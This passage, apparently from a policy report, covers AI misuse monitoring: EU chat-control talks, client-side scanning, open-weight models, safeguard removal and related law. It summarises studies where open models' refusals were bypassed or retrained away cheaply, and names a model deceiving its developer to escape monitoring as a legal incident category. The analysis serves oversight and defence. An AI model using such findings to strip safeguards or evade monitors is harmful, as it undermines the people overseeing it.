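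The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Council would let companies search all users voluntarily, while Parliament would require them to search only the messages of particular suspects. The Council of the EU (2026) noted in June that neither side wanted general orders to search all users. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* reports that the negotiators had also provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. At least nine countries want voluntary searches to cover new images and grooming, while some want them limited to known images. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reported on October 1 that a sixth round of talks had ended without agreement on private chats.

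A document leaked on December 1 shows that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). On the same day, nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*), a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the law. The next round of talks is due on December 8. If it fails, the temporary exemption continues to apply.

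These four years partly support both sides of the argument about expansion. Legislators removed the most intrusive parts of the original plan, which suggests that public opposition can keep a search narrow. But a protection that seemed settled in June was in question again by December, and a technical system built to comply with it would outlast the political agreement behind it.

### Warning the user and reporting the user

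Apple announced Communication Safety, which warns children about nude pictures, on the same day as its photo-matching plan. In the original version, the phone would notify parents when a child under 13 viewed or sent a nude picture despite the warning. New America warned that this could expose LGBTQ+ children to abuse at home. Apple removed the automatic message to parents before releasing the feature in December 2021.

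Both detectors examined private pictures on the phone, using software that Apple chose. Apple kept the one that informs only the user and dropped the one that could report the user. The two also used different technology, so this isn't a clean test, but Apple also removed the message to parents, which suggests that the recipient of the alert was a large part of the problem. A comment that Tsai quotes similarly distinguishes Apple's nudity warnings, which protect children from receiving and sending nude pictures, from the EU proposal, which is meant to catch adults who share abuse material.

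The systems that Abelson and colleagues criticise would reveal what they find to the authorities. Android's scam warnings and similar phone features reveal it to the person holding the phone, so most of the case against client-side scanning doesn't apply to them. Levy and Robinson similarly suggested that a model on the phone could look for signs of grooming, warn the possible victim and encourage them to report the conversation. Nobody else would see the conversation unless the victim agreed.

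An update could still make a classifier that only warns the user send its results to someone else. If the phone already runs the classifier on every incoming message, a developer needs to add only a few lines of code. Researchers can easily check for this in an app that never sends anything, because any new traffic is suspicious. An app that already sends statistics about its warnings, as WhatsApp does, is harder to check because extra information could be sent with the statistics.

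Some AI detectors fall between warning and reporting. Software on a work laptop might alert the employer when someone tries to misuse an AI model. For the employee, that is a report, even though the employer owns the laptop and nobody contacts the police. A detector might also block a request without telling anyone. This protects the user's privacy, but a government that controlled the blocking criteria could use the detector for censorship.

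### Known images and open-ended text

A known abuse image is illegal for almost anyone to possess, and a person has already confirmed what it shows. A request to an AI model rarely has such a fixed meaning. "How do I get past this login page?" could come from a thief, a security tester or someone who has forgotten a password, and checking the question against a list couldn't show which.

The EU's temporary exemption sets different rules for these tasks. A company can report a match with a known image automatically, but a person must confirm a new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Software that scans text may look only for patterns that point to possible abuse, and must not be able to determine what the conversation is about. These rules concern messages between people, so they presumably don't cover prompts to a chatbot. Even if they did, it would be hard to design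 a monitor for AI misuse that meets the condition on text, because the monitor has to detect what the user is trying to do.

Matching images against a list produces far fewer errors than using a classifier to look for new abuse images. If a messaging service carried 5 billion images a day, matching would produce about 150 false matches at the rate Apple measured. A classifier that wrongly flagged one image in 1,000 would produce 5 million false positives. Detectors for AI misuse often have a false-positive rate of around 1% per item, more than 300,000 times Apple's rate.

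Apple's threshold wouldn't solve this. If 1% of harmless conversations were falsely flagged, someone who had 3,000 of them with an AI model in a year would collect about 30 flags. A security tester's false flags would also share one innocent cause, whereas Apple could treat false matches between photos as independent.

The success of image matching is therefore poor evidence that a reporting detector for AI conversations would work. It better supports using detectors for a few narrow tasks, such as recognising known abuse images or known malware in files that someone uploads to a chatbot.

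The worry about hidden purposes, however, is stronger for text. An inspector can at least count the entries on a list of images and ask where each one came from, but a text classifier has no such list. A company could retrain it to flag people planning a labor strike in addition to people planning a cyberattack.

### When the provider already has the text

The company behind an encrypted messenger can't read its users' conversations, so scanning their phones would create new access. An AI provider normally has to receive a prompt in readable form to answer it. Checking that prompt for misuse on the provider's servers doesn't give the text to another company or require a search on the user's phone. The objection to searching everyone's devices therefore doesn't apply to ordinary provider-side monitoring.

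Several other objections do apply. The provider's criteria are mostly hidden, it monitors all its customers, and a government could press it to look for more. Customers have somewhat more control than they would with a scanner built into their phones, because they can keep a subject out of their prompts or use another service.

The dispute over Apple's 2021 plan showed that where a search takes place can matter even when the company already has access to the content. Apple held the keys to its customers' iCloud photos and could have searched them on its own servers, as Google and Microsoft did with photos in their clouds. Critics still objected to moving the search onto the phone, because a later version could have checked everything there. Apple planned to check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but it had chosen that limit itself. An AI company that put a detector on its customers'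 laptops to report what it found would face the same objection. If the model ran on the company's own servers, the company would also gain little from the detector, since it could already check prompts when they arrived.

The comparison with encrypted messaging is much closer when an AI model runs on the user's device. A detector that reported the conversation to the model's maker or the police would reveal text that only the user had, just as Apple's design would have revealed photos that only the user could see if they had been end-to-end encrypted.

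The comparison with client-side scanning is also close for newer systems that send an alert without showing the conversation to the provider's staff, much as Apple's vouchers would have stayed sealed unless enough photos matched. The search is narrower than one on a phone, because it covers only what the customer sends to the AI service and can't spread to the customer's other files.

But a detector in these systems could also have a hidden function, like the face recognition in the Imperial College experiment. Attestation can prove that a server is running the detector an auditor approved, but not that the detector has only one purpose. To have much confidence in that, the auditor would need to examine the provider's training process and data as well as test the finished detector.

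## What monitoring remains when model weights are public?

A provider can monitor its customers because it runs the model they use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the developer's involvement. Suppose a fraudster downloads GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) published in August 2026, and uses it to write fake bank notices. Zhipu receives no prompts to check and has no account to suspend. It can release a safer version or recommend a guard model, but it can't make anyone use either.

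Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that nobody can recall copies of public model weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the developer's loss of control as permanent.

A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but that training offers little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. AISI has no such interest, and refusals barely slowed its tests of other recent open models. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards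 at about $1,200.

### Who runs the copy

On a private machine, only the owner can read the prompts, and the owner can delete any detector. How many people can run a model this way depends on its size. At 4 bits per parameter, Gemma 4 31B takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would need 160 gigabytes, which requires an expensive workstation. The strongest open model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, and would need 1.4 terabytes and a server full of data-centre chips.

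A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its employees much as a provider monitors customers, by logging prompts, adding a guard model and comparing accounts. But eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that the company has to set up the logging, monitoring and access controls itself. Some companies fail to set up even the access controls. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists unprotected company servers among the places where criminals get free use of a model.

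The security firms SentinelOne and Censys found about 175,000 machines running open models that anyone on the internet could reach. According to *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, roughly 30% were in China and 20% in the United States. The researchers could read the standing instructions on about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm. The survey did not cover machines behind firewalls, so it can't show how common misuse is on private machines.

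The third possibility is a commercial host, a company that runs open models on its own computers and sells access to them. It is in almost the same position as a closed model's provider. It receives every prompt, knows which account is paying and can suspend that account. It also has the weights, so it can read the model's activations with a probe or have the model assess its own conversations.

### What hosts do with this position

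Much business use of open models goes through hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that production users often reach these models through a hosted API. PromptArmor's *Identifying international model use in third party vendors* describes software firms that sign up with an American host and begin offering open models soon afterwards. Glean, which sells workplace search, added the host Fireworks in June 2026 and GLM-5.2 a month later.

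Nobody knows what share of open-model use goes through hosts, because private machines don't report their traffic. Hosts probably handle most use of the largest models, which few people can run themselves, and a smaller share of the use of models that fit on a laptop.

Hosts differ in how much they monitor. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, which serves open models alongside Claude, describes automated classifiers that check prompts and answers and look for recurring abuse. Fireworks has told customers that by default it doesn't store prompts or answers for open models, which protects privacy but prevents it from searching old conversations. Together AI has offered a guard model that customers can switch on. This suits a developer worried about its own users, but a customer who intends misuse would leave it off.

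In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported on malware called LameHug, which it tentatively linked to Russian military intelligence. The malware used an open-weight model from Alibaba to generate commands for the infected computer, sending its requests through Hugging Face's hosting service. The attackers could have run the model themselves, but because they used a host, a company was in a position to see the requests and cut them off.

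This kind of monitoring is limited because many hosts sell the same model. A user banned by one host can get an identical model from another, whereas a user banned by Anthropic loses access to Claude until they can open another account. A strict host may therefore lose customers without preventing much harm. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes obligations that extend to all hosts, which would reduce this problem in countries that adopted them.

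### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since developers can't monitor a published model, some try to make it less dangerous before release. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model learns less of it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. Some versions of the filter discarded all of these documents, while others used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones for the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

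The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged possible answers to questions about the missing subject one at a time. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. But this attack took only 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a government or a large criminal group could afford far more.

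Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An AI agent that can search the web might find such passages itself, although a person who can find them has less need of the model. The test questions measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

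Hacking is harder to filter out. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that many attacks depend on general reasoning about software, which a model can learn without seeing examples of attacks. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro supports this. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

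The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in Moonshot's own test of how well models exploit software flaws, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

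The new training raised the score by 57 points, and removing the hacking material lowered it by only 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Most of the improvement must have come from the remaining training, such as the programming tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so it may also have kept any hacking knowledge already in K3. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were never trained on the text that was filtered out.

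Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts brought K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, while the uncut version would have been well above it. But the cuts do little to protect the target of an attack, since an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Another approach is to leave the knowledge in the model but try to make it hard to recover. Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to withhold what it knows, and a little further training can undo that, so researchers have looked for deeper changes. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that harmful requests scramble its internal activations, while harmless requests produce the same activations as before.

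Safeguards like circuit breaking have a poor record. O'Brien and colleagues cite many studies in which attackers undid such safeguards within a few hundred steps of further training. In their own tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the new training had nothing to do with biology. Honest companies often retrain open models on their own documents, so they could remove the protection by accident.

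Circuit breaking's one advantage over filtering was that it stopped models from using dangerous passages placed in the prompt. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the dangerous information.

### Guard models and tests before release

Some developers publish a guard model alongside the main one. Meta offers Llama Guard and other protective tools for its Llama models. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Companies that use it write their own safety rules, which the model takes as input along with the content it classifies. They can therefore change what counts as a violation without retraining the model.

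These guards make many mistakes, especially on politely worded requests, but they give a host or small company a detector it might not be able to build itself.

A developer can also test before release what a malicious user might achieve with a model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made a version that no longer refused harmful requests and trained it further in biology and hacking. This version performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than other open models, but not by enough to add much to what was already freely available. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to publish.

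This is a better test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests, since anyone can alter that model. It depends on the testers putting in as much effort as future attackers, who will have better methods and more time. The comparison with other open models also has a weakness, because a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk.

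Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls these temporary guardrails and contrasts them with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Fasano and colleagues easily got past the safeguards a month later, so the delay seems to have achieved little beyond giving selected security firms a short head start.

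### Why developers publish weights anyway

Open models avoid many of the privacy problems of provider-side monitoring. A hospital that runs one on its own servers doesn't have to send patients' records to another company, negotiate over retention or trust attested hardware. The provider can't withdraw the model, raise its price or secretly change it. Small open models also work without an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone.

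Outside researchers need open models too. Karne and Mishra and colleagues showed how badly many monitors do on requests that a model answers. Their experiments required reading the models' activations, which outsiders could not have done with Claude or ChatGPT.

Public weights can also help defenders, because a provider's filters can't always distinguish them from attackers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that Hugging Face had to stop using commercial services in order to analyse the logs of the attack. Moonshot similarly argues that more organisations could check old software that gets little attention for flaws if they had a capable model of their own.

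Monitored services could meet some of these needs by approving trusted defenders in advance. That wouldn't help someone who needs a model during an emergency and hasn't yet applied, or who doesn't want a foreign company to decide whether they qualify.

### How far behind are open models?

The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a public closed model first reached each leading open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

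Hacking ability seems to reach open models somewhat more slowly than general ability does. AISI compared open and closed models on separate hacking tasks and on attacks through simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that combines several hacking tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes an average for general ability.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
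|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models may lag further behind than public tests suggest, because developers can train their models to do well on questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. But on AISI's private hacking tests, the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

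Monitoring a closed model therefore delays, but does not prevent, people getting the same dangerous ability from a model that no provider controls. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, because it could build complete attacks on software by itself. In a test of building exploits for the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts. GLM-5.3, which anyone could download less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, succeeded in 50.

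Fasano and colleagues report that the selected defenders used Mythos Preview during those months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. How much this helped depends on how many of the flaws the software's owners fixed before similar models became public.

A delay is worth much less when an attacker doesn't need the newest model. Open models could write a convincing fake bank notice years ago, and a scammer gains little from using a better one. Monitoring a closed model can still catch careless scammers, but it can't stop others from writing these notices with an open model.

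### Does monitoring push misuse towards open models?

Attackers have an obvious reason to switch to open models if only closed ones are closely watched. SecureWorld's *Alert* relays critics' similar view of policy, that restricting American models without a plan for foreign open ones doesn't slow the spread of hacking ability and leaves American defenders worse off. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that privately run models could help criminals with many parts of their work, from breaking into a network to extending their access.

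Some attackers clearly use open models, as in the case of LameHug. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots sold under the name WormGPT and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, while the other used xAI's Grok, a closed model, through its API. Intezer says that attackers avoid ordinary paid accounts because providers look for abuse and payments can be traced. But several of the alternatives it lists, such as stolen keys, still give attackers access to closed models.

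None of this shows how many attackers switched because of monitoring. An attacker might choose an open model to save money even if nobody monitored the closed one. Running AISI's longest simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which is closed, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are open.

The available records are also one-sided. Anthropic's threat reports describe many attackers who kept using Claude despite its monitoring, but Anthropic wouldn't see those who left. Misuse on a private machine may come to light only if investigators seize the computer or find traces of the model in an attack. The lack of evidence for a large shift to privately run models is therefore weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

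Even if many attackers do switch, monitoring still forces them to use a model that is several months behind. If they also want to avoid hosts, they need hardware and the skill to run the model themselves.

### Where oversight is still possible

Repositories such as Hugging Face distribute most open models and can refuse to host a model. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an extremist message board, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times and could share their copies. A repository can also make users apply for access, as Meta did with its first Llama model in February 2023, but someone posted those weights online about a week later. Repositories can therefore slow the spread of a little-known model, but they can't contain one that many people want.

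Cloud companies that rent out chips are harder to use for monitoring than hosts that serve models. The customer installs the software, so the cloud company normally sees how much computing the customer uses but not the prompts. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses three possibilities:

- The cloud company could verify customers' identities, which some critics consider incompatible with privacy rules.
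- If it serves the model itself, it could keep and inspect logs only when a very precise detector finds signs of particular kinds of misuse.
- It could look for unusual patterns of computing, such as the long runs an attacker might use to search for software flaws.

The last of these looks weak. One of AISI's simulated attacks used 100 million tokens and cost less than $50 with an open model, too little to stand out on any cloud company's bills. Identity checks are more useful for finding the culprit after an attack, unless the attacker rented the machine with stolen details.

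Chip suppliers are even further from the misuse. They can't read prompts, but governments can restrict whom they sell to, which makes it harder to train large models or serve them to many people. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays the argument that efficient open models have made such controls partly obsolete, since people can run these models without relying on a few large cloud companies. Buyers can also evade the controls. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Restrictions on new chips also don't affect the graphics cards people already own, which are enough to run a model the size of Gemma 4 31B.

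The remaining option is to protect the target, which works whichever model the attacker used and wherever it ran. A scam detector on the victim's phone reads the message that arrives, so it doesn't matter whether Claude, a hosted copy of GLM-5.3 or a person wrote it. Companies that make DNA to order can check the requested sequence for dangerous organisms without knowing what software the customer used.

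Software makers can protect their users by shortening the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, it turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Monitoring a closed model could not have stopped this, but the attacks would have failed on any computer that already had the update.

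## What do laws and regulators expect?

Few laws directly address monitoring AI users. Companies have to work out what to monitor from rules about powerful models, serious incidents, personal data and child abuse material. Legislators mostly wrote these rules for separate purposes, so a company may be required to know how people misuse its model while collecting as little information about them as it can.

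### Watching a model after release

The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model has such risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and track and report serious incidents. None of these rules expressly requires the developer to read users' conversations.

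The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains the AI Act's requirements in more detail. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* describes it as a voluntary tool to help developers show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it, but the Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commits signatories to "post-market monitoring", which means gathering information about a released model's capabilities and effects. Only a few of the chapter's eleven example methods, such as privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis, require access to users' traffic. The others include bug bounties, user feedback, and watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model.

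A company that offers its own model as a service must monitor the model within that service. OpenAI, for example, couldn't meet the commitment by reading public forums without also monitoring ChatGPT. But the Code doesn't require the company to store the text of conversations, so zero data retention (ZDR), customer-held logs and confidential computing all seem compatible with it, provided the company still learns enough to judge the risks.

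Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties. The Act exempts free, open-source models from some paperwork, unless they have systemic risk. The developer of a downloaded model would have to rely on the methods that don't need users' traffic, which can work in some cases. For instance, the LameHug malware contacted Alibaba's model while it ran, so someone studying known malware could have found that it used that model.

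The Code also calls for safety measures that suit how a developer releases its model and can withstand attempts to retrain it. Examples include filtering the training data and delaying publication of the weights. If a model's risks become unacceptable, signatories must take steps that can include withdrawing or recalling it, but they cannot do this for copies on other people's computers. The most useful parts of the Code for open-weight models are therefore those that apply before release.

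People who alter a published model rarely take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that.

The Code also gives outside researchers some rights. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This limit is firmer than some of the terms in OpenAI's embedded assessments, but it covers tests of the model, not of the company's monitoring.

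The EU's AI Office took on its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026, a date that ComplexDiscovery notes this year's changes to the AI Act didn't postpone. The Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code's drafters assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

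### Keeping logs

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets access to essential services. These systems must automatically record events that help people trace risks and check how the system is working. The system's maker and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These rules don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, before the original August 2 deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new deadlines are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

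A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, but a recruitment tool built on one can be. If a company uses such a tool under a ZDR agreement, the model's provider can still discard the prompts, because the duty to keep logs covers only those each party controls. The company and the tool's maker would have to keep their own. Customer-held storage fits this rule well, as does a detector on a work laptop if the employer saves its records. The logs have to show relevant events, which may not require the full text of every exchange.

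The amending law also added a ban that took effect much sooner, on December 2, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. A company that serves an image model can check every picture before showing it to the user, but a developer that publishes the weights has to prevent such images through training, which someone else can undo.

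### Reporting serious incidents

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws, like the EU's Code, set deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
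| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
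| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Most of the misuse monitoring finds would fall outside these rules. California counts four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The fourth is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A romance scam run with Claude Code wouldn't qualify, nor would most of the espionage campaigns Anthropic has described. The EU's categories are broader because a single death can be enough to qualify.

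These deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. California's begins on discovery, and the Code's begins when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code also covers disruption of infrastructure that a model is "reasonably suspected" of causing, so certainty isn't necessary. But Latham & Watkins find that the Code's reporting criteria are unclear, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same event.

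A developer that can't see how people use its model has to learn of incidents from others. Signatories to the Code must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. California's system also accepts reports from the public. These sources can reveal an attack, but they often can't show which AI model the attacker used, because a fake bank notice written by GLM-5.3 on a private computer, for example, looks like one written by any other model.

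When customers hold the logs, the provider may depend on them to discover an incident, but the evidence still exists, whereas under ordinary ZDR it may not. The Code's preamble warns that information leading up to an incident can be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a company hears about it, and says companies should therefore start tracking it beforehand.

The EU and California differ most on whether companies must monitor. A company that monitors less will discover fewer incidents and so face fewer reporting deadlines. The EU's Code limits that advantage by requiring signatories to monitor. SB 53 imposes no general duty to watch users, but large developers must publish how they identify critical safety incidents and follow what they publish. A regulator could therefore punish a company more easily for ignoring its plan than for having a weak one.

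### Limiting the data a monitor collects

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company to have a legal basis for handling personal data, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data once it is no longer needed for its purpose. A provider will usually argue that preventing misuse is a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on users. The law's preamble lists preventing fraud and protecting computer networks as examples. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, also mentioned fraud detection and better threat detection in a December 2024 opinion on AI models.

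A provider must show both that its monitoring has a good purpose and that a less intrusive method wouldn't work about as well. Technical evidence about monitoring therefore matters legally. Tests showing that some attacks appear only across many requests support storing a history. But a provider that can search logs in the customer's own storage will find it harder to argue that it needs a copy on its own servers. People also discuss health, religion and sex with chatbots, and monitoring those conversations needs stronger justification.

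Automated bans may also conflict with the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. Those people can often ask for a human to review the decision. Losing an account needed for work might count as a significant effect. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a severity score from a sealed detector might count as an automated decision if an employee suspends the account without being able to read the conversation. The provider could reduce this risk by letting the user show the conversation to a reviewer.

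The EU's rules on the confidentiality of messages probably don't protect conversations with a chatbot, but a related rule affects detectors on a phone or laptop. A company needs the user's consent to read information from a device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. In guidelines from 2024, the Data Protection Board treated sending the results of local processing back to a company as reading from the device. A scam detector that the user switches on and that warns only the user easily complies with these rules. An AI company that wanted to install a detector to report misuse would probably need consent, and the people it most wanted to catch could refuse.

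The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies from looking at users' communications, but de Mello Barreto lists several exceptions, including consent, the ordinary course of business and protection of the provider's rights and property. Companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies, although lawyers often question whether that is enough. These exceptions allow far more provider-side monitoring than is allowed in Europe.

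Privacy regulators' best-known rulings on chatbots concern how companies trained them. On May 6, 2026, for example, OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) announced that four Canadian regulators had found that OpenAI broke privacy laws when it first developed ChatGPT. Their findings don't settle how closely OpenAI may monitor its users for signs of danger, which had by then become a much more urgent question in Canada.

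### Reporting child abuse material without a duty to search

In the US, Section 2258A of Title 18 requires online services to report child sexual abuse material but expressly does not require them to look for it. Since 2024, a large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million for later ones. Providers must also keep the material they reported for a year, even if they have a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement.

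Courts have relied on the difference between reporting and searching because of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant to read someone's private messages. Under the private-search doctrine, a company that searches its own service for its own reasons doesn't need one, and it can pass what it finds to the police. But if the government made the company search, a court could treat the company as the government's agent. The search might then be illegal without a warrant, and a guilty person might go free because the court excluded the evidence.

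Defendants have argued that Section 2258A already turns companies into government agents. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *United States v. Rosenow*. De Mello Barreto quotes its reasoning that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", since companies can choose not to search. That reasoning would not apply to a law that ordered AI companies to scan every conversation.

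The doctrine may not cover files that only software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit considered four email attachments that Google's software had matched with known abuse images. No Google employee had opened them before a police officer did. The court ruled that the officer needed a warrant, because looking at the pictures revealed more than Google's private search had. Some other appeals courts have disagreed. A provider can protect its customers' privacy by not having staff read flagged conversations, but if the Ninth Circuit's view prevails, police may then need a warrant to read them.

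When the law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it, they have an incentive not to look. De Mello Barreto warns that AI companies might move to models on users' devices or to encrypted processing, which would leave them with nothing to report. The gap between Apple's and Meta's numbers of reports shows how much such figures can depend on a company's choices. The law allows companies to search, and Anthropic and others do so voluntarily, but a company that searches more carefully takes on more legal work and ends up with statistics that make it look worse.

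### Would banking rules be a better model?

American banks can't avoid their reporting duties by choosing not to monitor their customers' activity. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made them record customers' identities and transactions and report transactions above certain amounts. Later rules added a duty to report suspicious activity. An equivalent law for AI might require a provider to verify its customers' identities and keep records of certain requests, such as those about making a pathogen more dangerous.

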